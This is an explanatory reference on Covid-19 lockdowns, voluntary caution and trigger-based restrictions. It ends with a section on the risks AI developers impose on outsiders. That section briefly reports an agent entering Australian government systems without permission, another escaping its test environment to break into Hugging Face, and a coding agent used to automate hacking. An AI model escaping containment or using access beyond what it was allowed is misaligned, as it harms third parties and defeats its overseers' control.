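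Kerwin (2022), in *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, tested this in Malawi, where many people overestimate how easily HIV spreads. He told a randomly chosen group the true average risk of transmission, which is much lower than many had thought. Their sexual activity rose slightly on average, as ordinary risk compensation would predict. But it fell sharply among people who had started with the highest estimates of the risk, apparently because they now thought they had something to lose. In an earlier version, Kerwin (2018) estimated that a 1 percent increase in perceived risk reduced risk-taking by 2.3 percent among people with the lowest estimates and increased it by 2.9 percent among those with the highest.

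Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found something similar in an experiment with 3,610 people. They showed one group a high expert estimate of how infectious the virus was, showed another a low estimate, and gave a control group no estimate. The more infectious people believed the virus to be, the less willing they were to take precautions. Most participants had greatly overestimated the danger beforehand.

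If fatalism is common, a campaign that exaggerates the danger will backfire, and restrictions may work better than the models of substitution suggest, because someone who sees infection as inevitable has no reason to be careful until the risk falls. But the experiment measured what people were willing to do, and data on what they did during the pandemic suggest that fear usually influenced them more than fatalism.

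### Movement and spending in spring 2020

The effects of fear and official orders are hard to separate because both increase when infections do. A simple comparison of places with and without lockdowns therefore counts what people did out of fear as an effect of the orders. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, avoided this problem by comparing businesses on either side of a legal border. They used phone data on customer visits to 2.25 million US businesses from March to mid-May 2020, and recorded stay-at-home orders by county because many counties acted before their states did.

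One of their cases is the Quad Cities, a single urban area that spans the Mississippi. Moline and Rock Island, in Illinois, were under a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, across the river in Iowa, never were. People on both sides read the same local news and faced much the same outbreak, so a difference in visits probably reflects the order. Other comparisons used neighbouring counties that imposed orders on different dates, and the results were nearly the same.

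Visits fell by about 60 percentage points overall, and legal orders explain only about 7 of them. When Goolsbee and Syverson ignored the borders and simply compared businesses before and during an order, the apparent effect was about ten times as large. Several other findings point to fear as the main cause:

- Visits began to collapse before most of the orders took effect.
- They fell more in counties with more Covid-19 deaths, even within the same urban area.
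- Customers deserted large, busy shops more than small, quiet ones in the same industry.
- Visits fell by 8 percent when governments imposed orders and rose by only 5 percent when they lifted them.

The orders did shift visits from restaurants and bars towards food shops. An evening in a bar probably carries more risk of infection than a trip to the grocer, but a count of visits counts them equally. The comparison also misses any effect an order had across the border. If the Illinois order frightened people in Iowa into staying at home, the comparison would attribute their caution to fear alone, and the estimate of 7 points would be too low. Goolsbee and Syverson also checked whether customers travelled further to shop where no order applied, which would make the estimate too high, and found no sign of it.

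Other American studies agree in part. *Japan's voluntary lockdown* reports that Rojas and colleagues found no significant difference in new unemployment claims between states that had closed their schools and states that had not. Goolsbee and Syverson cite a much larger estimate by Gupta and colleagues, who attributed 60 percent of the fall in employment to state policy but could not rule out that the fall had begun before the policies.

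A comparison of Denmark and Sweden gives a similar result for spending. Denmark closed schools and much of the public sector from 11 March 2020, and a week later it shut malls, hairdressers and nightclubs and limited restaurants to takeaway. Sweden relied mainly on advice, although it banned gatherings of more than 500 people and later of more than 50. In *Pandemic, Shutdown and Consumer Spending*, Andersen, Hansen and colleagues (2020) examined the transactions of about 860,000 customers of a bank that operates in both countries. By early April, spending had fallen by 29 percent in Denmark and 25 percent in Sweden, relative to what they expected without the pandemic. They attribute the 4-percentage-point difference to the Danish shutdown.

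That small average combines opposite effects on young and old. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Social distancing laws cause only small losses of economic activity* (2020), young adults in Denmark cut their spending by around 10 percent more than young Swedes did, while elderly Danes cut theirs by around 5 percent less than elderly Swedes. The likely reason is an empirical example of strategic substitution: the shutdown kept the young at home, which lowered the risk for the old, who then went shopping more. The net fall in spending therefore understates how much the law changed people's behaviour.

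A small effect on movement can also have a large effect on infections. Suppose that two places start with the same number of infections, that contacts fall in proportion to visits, and that each case would infect 2.5 others in normal times. If visits fall by 53 percent in the first place and 60 percent in the second, each case infects about 1.18 others in the first and one in the second. After ten rounds of infection, which took roughly two months for Covid-19, the first place has five times as many new infections a day as the second. In practice the gap would be smaller, because people in the first place would notice the rising numbers and become more careful.

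### The dispute over deaths

The largest well-known estimate comes from Seth Flaxman and colleagues' *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020). They inferred past infections from deaths in eleven countries and assumed that the reproduction number could change only on the dates when governments introduced new measures. They concluded that lockdowns had reduced the reproduction number by 81 percent and that all the measures together had prevented about 3.1 million deaths by early May. (*Fear of Infection and the Common Good*, a paper on Italy's first lockdown, misreports the 81 percent as a reduction in the number of infections.) The eleven countries had recorded roughly 130,000 deaths by then, so the estimate implies that the measures prevented about 96 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred.

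That conclusion depends on what would have happened otherwise. Flaxman and colleagues' comparison assumes that, without government measures, people would have kept meeting as they did in February while hundreds of thousands died, and that only immunity would have slowed the epidemic. Nothing in the behaviour of Americans or Swedes that spring makes this believable. The model also does not account for voluntary caution, so if people stayed at home out of fear in the same week as a lockdown began, it attributes the effect to the lockdown.

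The reproduction number fell in Sweden too, without a lockdown. The model attributed the fall to a ban on public events, a measure it estimated to have had almost no effect in the other ten countries. Kristian Soltesz and colleagues (2020) reran the model and concluded that it could not reliably measure the effect of any single intervention, although they did not doubt that the interventions had slowed the virus.

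At the other extreme, Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke estimated in the first version of their review of published studies (2022) that lockdowns in Europe and the United States reduced Covid-19 deaths by 0.2 percent on average. Their book *Did Lockdowns Work?* (2023) raised this to about 3 percent for the spring of 2020. They compare lockdowns with a mild policy similar to Sweden's, based largely on recommendations, so their estimates include only what compulsion added to voluntary caution and official advice.

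Some other choices in the review push the estimate down. It defines a lockdown as any compulsory measure, so a mask rule can count as one. It leaves out epidemiological models like Flaxman's and studies of whether locking down early works better than locking down late. Timing could account for most of the benefit. If infections double every three and a half days, a lockdown that begins a week earlier starts when the epidemic is a quarter of the size. The first version of the review also gave one study most of the weight in its average.

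The Royal Society's 2023 review, *COVID-19: examining the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, included a much wider range of studies and looked mainly at transmission. It found that stay-at-home orders, distancing and limits on gatherings were repeatedly associated with less transmission, and that stricter measures had larger effects. Nearly all the studies were observational, and governments almost never introduced one measure at a time. The review therefore supports the claim that the measures worked as a package, but it cannot separate the effect of legal restrictions from that of voluntary caution. It also left out the economic and social harms.

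The two sides largely answer different questions. Flaxman and colleagues compare what happened with a world in which nobody reacts, while Herby and colleagues compare stricter laws with milder ones. A government needs to know how much its restrictions add to the caution people would show without them. The first comparison certainly overstates this effect. The second probably understates it, because countries with mild policies may have benefited from their neighbours' restrictions and because deaths depend heavily on timing.

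Denmark and Sweden again offer the most direct comparison. By August 2020 Denmark had had 200 excess deaths and Sweden 5,500, according to Andersen and colleagues' ProMarket article, *Social Distancing Laws Cause Only Small Losses of Economic Activity* (2020). Sweden has less than twice as many people, so its excess death rate was about fifteen times as high. The Danish shutdown probably does not explain the whole gap. Andersen and colleagues find that deaths in the two countries began to diverge only two weeks after the shutdown began, and Covid-19 took about three weeks on average to kill. Many of those who died in the first weeks of the divergence must therefore have caught the virus before the shutdown could protect them, which suggests that Sweden's outbreak was already larger. *Social Distancing Policies in the Coronavirus Battle*, which compares the two governments' measures up to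 October 2020, concludes that the relative effect of laws and recommendations is hard to determine.

It is well established that the large fall in contact in spring 2020 reduced infections, and nearly as well established that most of the fall in movement would have happened without legal orders. The orders probably reduced infections further, given the Danish experience and because small differences in contact compound. The number of deaths they prevented is known only to within a very wide range. An estimate of nearly 3 million deaths prevented in Europe is not credible as the effect of the orders alone, and a 3 percent reduction in deaths is hard to reconcile with the gap between Denmark and Sweden unless nearly all of that gap had other causes.

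## Restrictions switched on and off by the state of an epidemic

Governments that restricted contact in 2020 also had to decide when to start and when to stop. A trigger rule settles both questions in advance by specifying an indicator (such as daily hospital admissions), a value at which the restriction starts, and usually a lower value at which it ends. The gap between the two values keeps the restriction from switching on and off with every small change in the indicator.

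Such a rule creates a feedback loop in which infections drive the indicator, the indicator determines the restriction, and the restriction changes the number of infections. Engineers have a well-developed theory of such loops, and van Heusden, Stewart and colleagues (2023) apply it to epidemics in *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*. They point out that governments were already using feedback in 2020 when they tightened the rules as hospitals filled up, but informally and inconsistently.

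Two alternatives to a trigger rule, a lockdown with a fixed end date and a constant moderate restriction, do not adjust to the number of infections, so both depend on a good forecast. Suppose officials choose a constant restriction to hold the reproduction number at 1, but it turns out to be 1.1. If 6.5 days pass between a person's infection and the infections they cause, infections grow about two hundredfold in a year, unless immunity builds up or somebody reacts. Under a trigger rule, that growth would bring in a stricter measure.

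### The cost of delay

The indicator always describes the past. Suppose that infections double every 5 days, and that hospital admissions and the time officials need to decide add up to a lag of 15 days. Infections double three times during the lag, so they grow eightfold before the restriction takes hold. If hospitals can cope with at most 8,000 new infections a day, the restriction has to start when admissions reflect only 1,000. For a lag of L days and a doubling time of D days,

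trigger = tolerable peak / 2^(L/D).

An error in the doubling time D has a large effect on the peak because D is in the exponent. If infections actually double every 3 days, they grow 32-fold in 15 days, and the peak is four times as high as planned.

Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, found that in the spring of 2020 confirmed cases in Europe at first doubled about every 3 days, while most early publications gave a doubling time of 5 to 7 days. The effect of a new measure usually took at least 9 days to appear in the data. On 13 March the British government asked people with symptoms to isolate, and daily confirmed cases then rose about eightfold before departing from their earlier trend. A planner who assumed a doubling time of 6 days would have expected less than a threefold rise.

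The lag also matters when infections fall. Suppose the restriction in the first example makes infections halve every 10 days, and officials lift it when admissions reflect 500 new infections a day. Infections take 40 days to fall from 8,000 to 500. The restriction stays in force for another 15 days because the data and the decision lag, and by then infections are down to about 180. Once the restriction is lifted, infections start doubling again, pass 1,000 after 12 or 13 days and reach 8,000 another 15 days later.

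The result is a new wave about every twelve weeks. Infections vary by a factor of 45, although the two triggers differ only by a factor of two. With no lag, infections would move between 500 and 1,000. In practice, voluntary caution would flatten the waves somewhat.

The restriction is in force for 55 days out of every 82.5, or two-thirds of the time. Infections fall half as fast under the restriction as they rise without it, so each day without it requires two days with it. Any pair of triggers gives the same share, as long as few people have become immune. The lag doesn't affect the share either, but a longer lag makes the waves higher and each spell of restriction longer.

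In van Heusden and colleagues' simulations, a rule based on rapid public testing, with a 2-day delay, led to 80 percent fewer infections after an outbreak than a rule based on hospital data, with a 14-day delay. The testing rule also needed slightly less restriction in total. Results were similar whether officials revised the measures daily, weekly or every two weeks, but revising them every four weeks caused infections to oscillate.

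### Intensive-care triggers in Report 9

The best-known study of trigger rules is *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually called Imperial College's Report 9. Published on 16 March 2020, a week before Britain's first lockdown, it simulates the population of Great Britain person by person, with contacts at home, school, work and elsewhere.

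In the adaptive policy proposed by Ferguson and colleagues, people with symptoms isolate and their households quarantine throughout. Distancing by the whole population and the closure of schools and universities start when weekly new Covid-19 cases in intensive care exceed a set value, and end when they fall to a quarter of that value. Ferguson and colleagues chose intensive care cases because testing was most complete for the sickest patients. The drawback was that a measure's effect became visible only after two to three weeks.

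The table gives their results over two years for a basic reproduction number of 2.4. Britain could provide about 5,000 intensive-care beds in an emergency.

| Weekly intensive-care cases that start the restriction | Deaths | Peak intensive-care beds | Share of time in force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 8,700 | 1,200 | 78% |
| 100 | 13,000 | 1,800 | 77% |
| 200 | 24,000 | 3,200 | 74% |
| 300 | 34,000 | 4,000 | 74% |
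| 400 | 39,000 | 4,900 | 71% |

When restrictions started at 400 cases instead of 60, deaths more than quadrupled but the time under restriction hardly fell, as the arithmetic above would suggest. The threshold for lifting restrictions had no effect on the share of time they were in force, although lifting them sooner led to more deaths. The infectiousness of the virus had a much larger effect on that share, which was 55 to 61 percent with a basic reproduction number of 2.0 and 76 to 85 percent with 2.6.

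Changing the trigger could not make up for a restriction that was too weak. When schools and universities stayed open, at every trigger peak demand was at least about 10,000 beds, twice the number Britain had, and at least 85,000 people died.

Ferguson and colleagues also simulated a fixed-date policy, in which all restrictions end after five months. Infections then rise again and peak later in the year. The better the measures have worked, the larger this second epidemic is, because fewer people have become immune. They concluded that triggers are more robust to uncertainty than fixed durations.

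Their model leaves out most voluntary caution, although they thought people were highly likely to change their behaviour unprompted. Their projection of 510,000 deaths without any measures is therefore too high as a forecast, and actual waves under a trigger rule would probably have been flatter than the modelled ones.

### Staged alerts in Austin

The Austin area of Texas, with about 2.2 million people, used a rule of this kind. Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020) designed the first version at the request of the mayor and the county judge, and described it in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*. They looked for the rule that needed the fewest days of lockdown while keeping Covid-19 patients within the region's 3,240 available hospital beds.

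Under the best rule found, a lockdown starts when the seven-day average of daily hospital admissions exceeds 80. From October 2020, the trigger rises to 215. The lockdown ends when admissions are back below the trigger and Covid-19 patients fill less than 60 percent of the beds.

| Policy from March 2020 to September 2021 | Days of lockdown | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant lockdown | 555 | 81 |
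| Trigger rule | 135 | 2,929 |
| No lockdown after 1 May 2020 | 38 | 2,957 |

The last figure excludes deaths from lack of care, and about 23,000 patients in that scenario would not have received the critical care they needed. The trigger rule prevents this, but 79 percent of the population still catches the virus, and more than thirty times as many people die as under a constant lockdown. A rule that starts a lockdown only when hospitals are at risk allows any number of infections that hospitals can handle.

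In this design, a cautious trigger of 50 admissions would have added more than 150 days of lockdown. This seems to contradict Report 9, where the trigger hardly affected the time under restriction. Immunity probably explains the difference. In Duque and colleagues' model, the epidemic ends when most people have had the disease, and a low trigger postpones that point, whereas in Report 9 the measures keep most people uninfected until a vaccine arrives.

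The design also relied on the bold assumption that people at high risk would cut their own exposure by 95 percent. If they cut it by only 80 percent, the first trigger would have to fall from 80 admissions to 30, the lockdowns would last almost 350 days in total, and more than twice as many people would die.

*Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes the alert system that Austin introduced in May 2020 and its later versions. The system has four stages, and the city moves between them when average daily hospital admissions cross set values. The reproduction numbers below are for a population without immunity.

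| Stage | Daily admissions | Typical measures | Reproduction number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue | below 10 | no large gatherings, masks recommended | 2.29 |
| Yellow | 10–20 | compulsory masks, some limits on bars and indoor dining | 1.87 |
| Orange | 20–120 | no indoor dining, no medium-sized gatherings | 1.45 |
| Red | above 120 | stay-at-home order | 1.02 |

Yang and colleagues assumed that a day in each stage costs ten times as much as a day in the stage below. They then searched for the cheapest triggers that gave at least a 95 percent chance of having enough intensive-care beds. With these triggers, the city could expect to spend 14 days in the red stage over the following year. With only the yellow and red stages, it could expect to spend 65 days in red, and the red stage had to start at 90 admissions instead of 120. The intermediate stages probably help because they slow the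 growth of infections, so fewer accumulate during the lag.

The choice of indicator mattered as much as the number of stages. Confirmed cases rise and fall with the amount of testing, and deaths lag infections by weeks, so Yang and colleagues preferred hospital admissions. They compared their rule with one based on French policy, whose strictest stage started when Covid-19 patients filled 60 percent of intensive-care beds. In their simulations of Austin under the French rule, the city spent 39 days in the red stage and still had a 38 percent chance of running out of beds, because beds fill up only after infections have risen. Under a rule from the Harvard Global Health Institute, based on new cases, the city never ran out of beds but spent 42 days in the red stage. Yang and colleagues' rule had an advantage because they had fitted it to Austin, although they tested it on simulations they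 had not used to choose the triggers.

In October 2020 Austin's hospitals lowered their estimate of the intensive-care beds available for Covid-19 patients from 331 to 200, and Yang and colleagues calculated new, lower triggers for the orange and red stages. The city waited until admissions were rising to announce the change, to avoid undermining public trust. Austin entered the red stage on 23 December. The number of patients in intensive care peaked just below 200 on 12 January, and the red stage ended on 9 February.

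It had lasted 48 days, although the October simulations, which used the older triggers, had projected 0 to 16 days. Although the forecast was badly wrong, the rule kept patient numbers within capacity. With the original triggers, the city would probably have acted too late.

Yang and colleagues credit the move to the red stage with preventing an overwhelming surge. They also report that by March 2021 Austin's main county had recorded 73 Covid-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the alerts, and a red alert may have worked partly by frightening people.

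It was also uncertain how much a lockdown would reduce transmission. Duque and colleagues assumed that a renewed lockdown would cut it by 90 percent, while Yang and colleagues, with more data, estimated 78 percent for the red stage. According to *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data*, the reproduction number in Austin fell only to about 0.91 at its lowest, in April 2020, then rose to 1.7 by early June after Texas reopened.

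### England's regional tiers

On 14 October 2020, England introduced restrictions that depended more loosely on the state of the epidemic. The government assigned each area to one of three tiers. Ministers used their judgement to choose the tier, without a numerical trigger. *Tiered restrictions for COVID-19 in England* lists the factors they weighed: the level of transmission, how fast infections were rising, the ages of the people affected and the capacity of local health services.

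Tier 1 limited gatherings to six people and closed pubs and restaurants at ten in the evening. Tier 2 also banned households from mixing indoors. Tier 3 closed pubs that did not serve substantial meals and discouraged or prevented travel out of the area. The system lasted three weeks before a second national lockdown replaced it on 5 November. A stricter version of the tiers returned in December.

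*Modelling the impact of the tier system on SARS-CoV-2 transmission* (Laydon, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) estimated the reproduction number in 310 local areas and compared it with the measures in force. Tier 1 had no detectable effect beyond the national trend, tier 2 reduced transmission by 6 percent and tier 3 by 23 percent. The average reproduction number just before the tiers began was 1.3. A 6 percent reduction lowers that to 1.22, at which infections keep growing, while a 23 percent reduction lowers it to 1.0. When the national lockdown began, the reproduction number was below one in 29 percent of areas. Laydon and colleagues estimate that this share would have been 93 percent if every area had been in tier 3.

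Other studies found smaller effects. Davies, Barnard and colleagues (2021), in *Association of tiered restrictions and a second lockdown with COVID-19 deaths*, used phone movement data and social contact surveys to estimate reductions of 2 percent for tier 2 and 10 percent for tier 3. Zhang, Owen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the impacts of tiered restrictions introduced in England*, compared tier 3 neighbourhoods with a weighted group of tier 2 neighbourhoods where infections had followed the same trend. Over four weeks, tier 3 areas had 14 percent fewer infections in October and 20 percent fewer in December than they would have had in tier 2.

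These percentages measure different things, and a small change in the reproduction number compounds over several rounds of infection. By a rough conversion, Zhang and colleagues' October figure corresponds to a reproduction number 7 to 12 percent lower in tier 3 than in tier 2. Davies and colleagues' estimates imply a difference of 8 percent, and Laydon and colleagues' imply 18 percent. The lower figures seem more reliable because Zhang and colleagues had the best comparison group. However, some of their tier 2 areas later moved to tier 3, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

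By any of these estimates, tier 2 was too weak to stop infections from growing if they were spreading as fast as in early October. An area in tier 2 was therefore likely to end up in tier 3 or a lockdown, and to have more infections by then. Austin's orange stage was also too weak to stop growth in a population without immunity, but the city had a much stricter stage ready and a numerical threshold for starting it.

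### When early or repeated restrictions disappoint

An early restriction can fail because it is later lifted. Van Heusden and colleagues compared three policies with the same average strictness and the same number of people infected at the end. A policy that is strict first and looser later leads to 28 percent fewer infections overall than a steady one, while a policy that is loose first and strict later leads to almost twice as many. Acting early is better here, but all three policies keep restrictions in place throughout the comparison. Davies and colleagues found that an earlier autumn lockdown in England would have prevented deaths at first but led to a faster resurgence after January 2021, because more people would still have been susceptible.

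Carnehl and colleagues derive a condition for lifting a restriction safely. Infections fall when βxS is less than γ. Substituting their rule for voluntary caution, x = 1 − βVI/k, and solving for k, the dislike of staying in, gives

k < β²VIS / (βS − γ),

as long as the population has not reached herd immunity. Reopening bars and restaurants raises k, so it is safe only if k stays below the limit on the right-hand side. That limit is proportional to prevalence, so it falls as the restriction succeeds, because people who see few infections take few precautions. Low prevalence is therefore a poor sign that a restriction is no longer needed. It means that the next wave will start from a lower level.

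In one example, a measure that lowers k by a tenth starts on day 30. By day 50, almost any relaxation would make infections rise again. If the measure ends on day 90, then by about day 111 prevalence returns to nearly what it would have been without the measure.

Distancing fatigue makes this worse. In Carnehl and colleagues' simulation of the Chinese case, a lockdown cuts activity by 75 percent for a year, starting on the tenth day of the epidemic. About two months after it ends, infections peak with 27 percent of the population infected at once. The peak is 15 percent with the same tendency to fatigue but no lockdown, and 0.1 percent with neither. As the lockdown gets longer, the later peak first rises, and it falls only when the lockdown is very long.

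These figures illustrate a mechanism but do not measure it. Carnehl and colleagues chose the strength of fatigue so that the simulated peak would match the wave that followed China's reopening. But they used the infectiousness of the virus at the start of the pandemic, and the Omicron variant that caused the Chinese wave was far more contagious. Some of the effect they attribute to fatigue is probably due to that difference in contagiousness.

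In other models, the best policy is a steady restriction rather than alternating strict and loose ones. *Behavioral epidemiology* (Chakrabarti, Krasikov and Lamba, 2022) models a government that chooses lockdowns and testing while people choose how much to socialise. A vaccine arrives after one to two years. With parameters fitted to the United States, the best policy closes about 40 percent of the economy for about 14 months. People cut their social activities by about half over the same period, and the reproduction number stays close to one, so there are no repeated waves. About 350,000 people die in the model under this policy, compared with 750,000 without any lockdown. The actual death toll was more than 800,000 by early 2022.

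A steady restriction can do less harm than one switched on and off because each further cut in activity usually hurts more than the last. If the harm from distancing rises with the square of the cut, as Carnehl and colleagues assume, reducing activity by 60 percent all the time does a third less harm than reducing it by 90 percent for two-thirds of the time and not at all for the rest, even though the average reduction is the same. *Rational social distancing policy during epidemics with limited healthcare capacity* (Schnyder, Molina and colleagues, 2022) models an epidemic with limited hospital capacity and finds that the best policy also varies less over time when the government has to pay for its interventions.

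The government in Chakrabarti and colleagues' model knows how the disease spreads and how people will respond, so it can plan a 14-month lockdown and never need to revise it. Real governments lacked this knowledge, but a government without it could still come close to a steady policy by adjusting its measures often and in small steps. The models are therefore evidence against alternating strict lockdowns with full reopening, but much weaker evidence against adjusting restrictions as the epidemic changes.

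### Correcting mistakes

Van Heusden and colleagues tested how much one needs to know about an epidemic to control it with a feedback rule. They simulated 400 epidemics with basic reproduction numbers from 1.04 to 5.18 and delays of 4 to 28 days between infection and hospital admission. Under a plan fixed in advance, infections exceeded 13,500 in 40 percent of the simulations. Under a single feedback rule that revised the measures every two weeks, infections stayed below 550 in all 400. With the feedback rule, uncertainty about the epidemic affected the strictness of the measures instead of the number of infections.

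Their rule sets the permitted change in activity at

K₁e + K₂(the sum of all past values of e),

where e is the gap between the target and the current count, both on a logarithmic scale, and K₁ and K₂ determine how strongly the rule responds. The logarithm makes it possible to follow the trend without knowing what fraction of infections the tests find, provided that the fraction stays the same. The second term matters when people stop complying. In one simulation the measures suddenly became less effective, and the rule tightened them until infections were back at the target. A rule without the second term, which is closer to what most governments did, stabilised infections at a higher level.

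Switching restrictions on and off in this way depends on infected people recovering within weeks. Because they do, prevalence falls soon after contact does, and a sufficiently strict measure can bring the indicator back below its trigger. Van Heusden and colleagues assume that such a measure exists, and note that many governments considered it too costly for very contagious variants.

Hospitals reported admissions every day, so officials who set a trigger badly or misjudged the strength of a lockdown could see the result within a few weeks and change course. Austin lowered its triggers after finding that it had fewer hospital beds than it had thought, and England moved to a national lockdown when its tiered restrictions failed to stop infections from rising. These corrections came too late for people who had already fallen ill, but a government that made an error one month could still bring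 infections down the next.

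## The risks AI developers impose on others, and how rivals respond

AI models can harm outsiders in at least three ways: people can misuse them, intruders can break into systems that depend on them, and the models can act outside anyone's control. Most potential victims have no say in what developers train or release, so the first premise of the argument for restrictions, that actors ignore part of the harm they cause, looks at least as strong for AI as for epidemics. The third premise, that nobody undoes a restriction, looks weaker, because when one developer holds back, its rivals may not.

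### Who bears the harm

All three kinds of harm have occurred on a small scale. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that spies had used its coding agent, which carries out programming tasks by itself, to automate major stages of a hacking campaign. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* cites this case and adds that a hijacked agent with access to several systems can spread damage from the firm that uses it to customers, partners and critical infrastructure. The Chinese news report *国庆黄金周AI巨头动态* (虎嗅网, 2026) says that an experimental OpenAI agent entered Australian government systems without permission in June 2026 and that OpenAI did not report this until September. *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026) also mentions an agent that escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

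An epidemic consists of many small events, so the total harm over millions of outings is fairly predictable. Small AI incidents are similar, but courts can deal with them more easily than with infections. The Australian government could find out whose agent had entered its systems, whereas hardly anyone can prove who gave them a virus.

Much of the concern about AI, however, is about a rare loss that would fall on everybody at once. There are no past cases from which to estimate its probability, and in the worst case nobody would survive to sue. A company also cannot lose more than it is worth. If a release has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. A company worth $1.4 trillion, 虎嗅网's valuation of OpenAI, would go bankrupt long before it had paid in full. Its owners therefore have a financial reason to count only $1.4 billion of the $10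 billion, even if the law makes the company liable for all the damage.

People who disagree about much else agree that liability law is not enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to keep existing liability law and add regulation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, calls liability a vital tool but thinks it "cannot do the job on its own" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

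### Too cautious for profit, too bold for society

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* gives the clearest formal account of an AI externality. It concerns businesses that use AI, such as banks and hospitals. A firm chooses how widely to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on security, d. Its expected profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)]·λθα − d.

The first two terms are the gain from using AI, which grows with the model's capability θ and the firm's readiness μ but levels off as deployment becomes harder to manage. The fraction α/(α + d) is the probability of a breach, which rises with deployment α and falls with security spending d. A breach costs λθα, where λ is higher for firms that are worse at containing damage. The cost depends on capability because firms tend to give more capable systems wider access before the necessary controls are ready. In a 2026 survey that the paper cites,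 74 percent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary.

If breaches were impossible, the firm would choose α = θ + μ. When λθ is greater than one, the best level is

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ).

For each unit of deployment, the firm spends √(λθ) − 1 on security and still expects to lose √(λθ) to breaches. The reduction is the sum of these two amounts.

Outsiders lose too. If their losses are e times the firm's, the social damage from a breach is (1 + e) times the private loss. A planner who controls both deployment and security solves the same problem with (1 + e)λ in place of λ:

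α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√((1 + e)λθ).

In the paper's example of financial services, θ and μ are 2, λ is 1.25 and e is 1. Without any risk of breaches, the firm would deploy 4 units. With that risk it deploys 1.84, while the formula gives 0.53 for the planner. A regulator who can limit deployment but cannot make the firm spend more on security would allow only 0.26. These units don't correspond to any real-world measure. The paper scales λ to industry data on the cost of breaches and assumes the value of e.

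The firm is like a susceptible person who stays home to avoid illness but ignores the people they might infect later. It can even become more cautious as capability rises. In the paper's healthcare example, deployment falls from 1.5 to 1.0 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, because the damage from a breach grows faster than the gain in productivity. Deployment rises again once capability passes 2.

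Developers bear even less of the damage than these firms do, since a bank that is breached is the first to lose money. Developers lose sales if customers become cautious, but they may also earn revenue from attackers who misuse a model until those attackers are caught. The gap between private and social cost is therefore probably larger for developers, although no estimate comparable to Korinek and Bethune's seems to exist.

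The model leaves out benefits to outsiders, which weigh against the risks. If a defender uses AI to find a flaw in widely used software and the maker repairs it, everyone who installs the repair is safer, including people who never paid for the AI. Amodei argues more broadly that well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

If each unit of deployment brings outsiders a benefit b, the planner's choice rises by b. In the financial example, the firm deploys too little if b is more than 1.31, about a third of what the first unit is worth to the firm. (This extension is original to this reference.) For a model that finds software flaws, the balance of benefit and harm depends largely on who gets access first and how quickly people install patches. A restriction that keeps the model from defenders as well as attackers gives up much of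 the benefit.

### Better safeguards and bolder deployment

Risk compensation could also occur with AI, if better safeguards lead firms to deploy it more widely or give it more access. The paper proves that a firm with better containment, meaning a lower λ, deploys more. Its formulas also imply that the firm's expected loss from breaches at that level of deployment is α√(λθ). The table's last column is calculated here from the paper's parameters.

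| Sector | Severity of a breach (λ) | Deployment | Expected breach losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthcare | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Financial services | 1.25 | 1.84 | 2.91 |
| Industrial | 1.14 | 1.98 | 2.99 |
| Retail | 0.71 | 2.62 | 3.12 |

A hospital that improved its containment to the level of a shop would expect to lose 56 percent more to breaches, because it would use AI much more widely. The hospital would still benefit overall, since its productivity gains would exceed the extra losses. Outsiders would also suffer 56 percent more damage, but would not share in the profit.

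Better containment raises expected losses whenever deployment is below (θ + μ + 1)/2, which is 2.5 here. Dasaratha's condition for masks to increase infections also has a halfway mark, for a similar reason. People or firms that have cut back a lot respond strongly when each act becomes less dangerous. In this example, once λ is below about 0.78, further improvements in containment reduce expected losses.

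There is little evidence that this happens in practice. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model with hacking skills close to those of its more advanced models. According to 吕, it came with cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic had previously used only on stronger models. Without them, Anthropic might have restricted the model or made it less capable, so the safeguards probably led to wider deployment. It is unknown whether they also led to more harm, and researchers would need comparable counts of incidents before and after such releases to find out.

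### Why shared ruin may not deter a race

A developer would suffer from a global catastrophe along with everyone else, whereas the infected person in the SIR models no longer has to fear infection. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this shared exposure has no effect on how careful developers are in a race.

In Tan's model, two rivals compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The system is worth V if it is safe, which has probability π. If it isn't, ruin costs each rival D. The first to deploy pays an investment cost I, and the other gets a share S of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The expected payoffs are

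leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A rival deploys as soon as leading is worth more than following. The expected cost of ruin, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs and cancels when one sets them equal. The race therefore ends in deployment once V reaches

I / ((1 − 2S)π),

however large D is.

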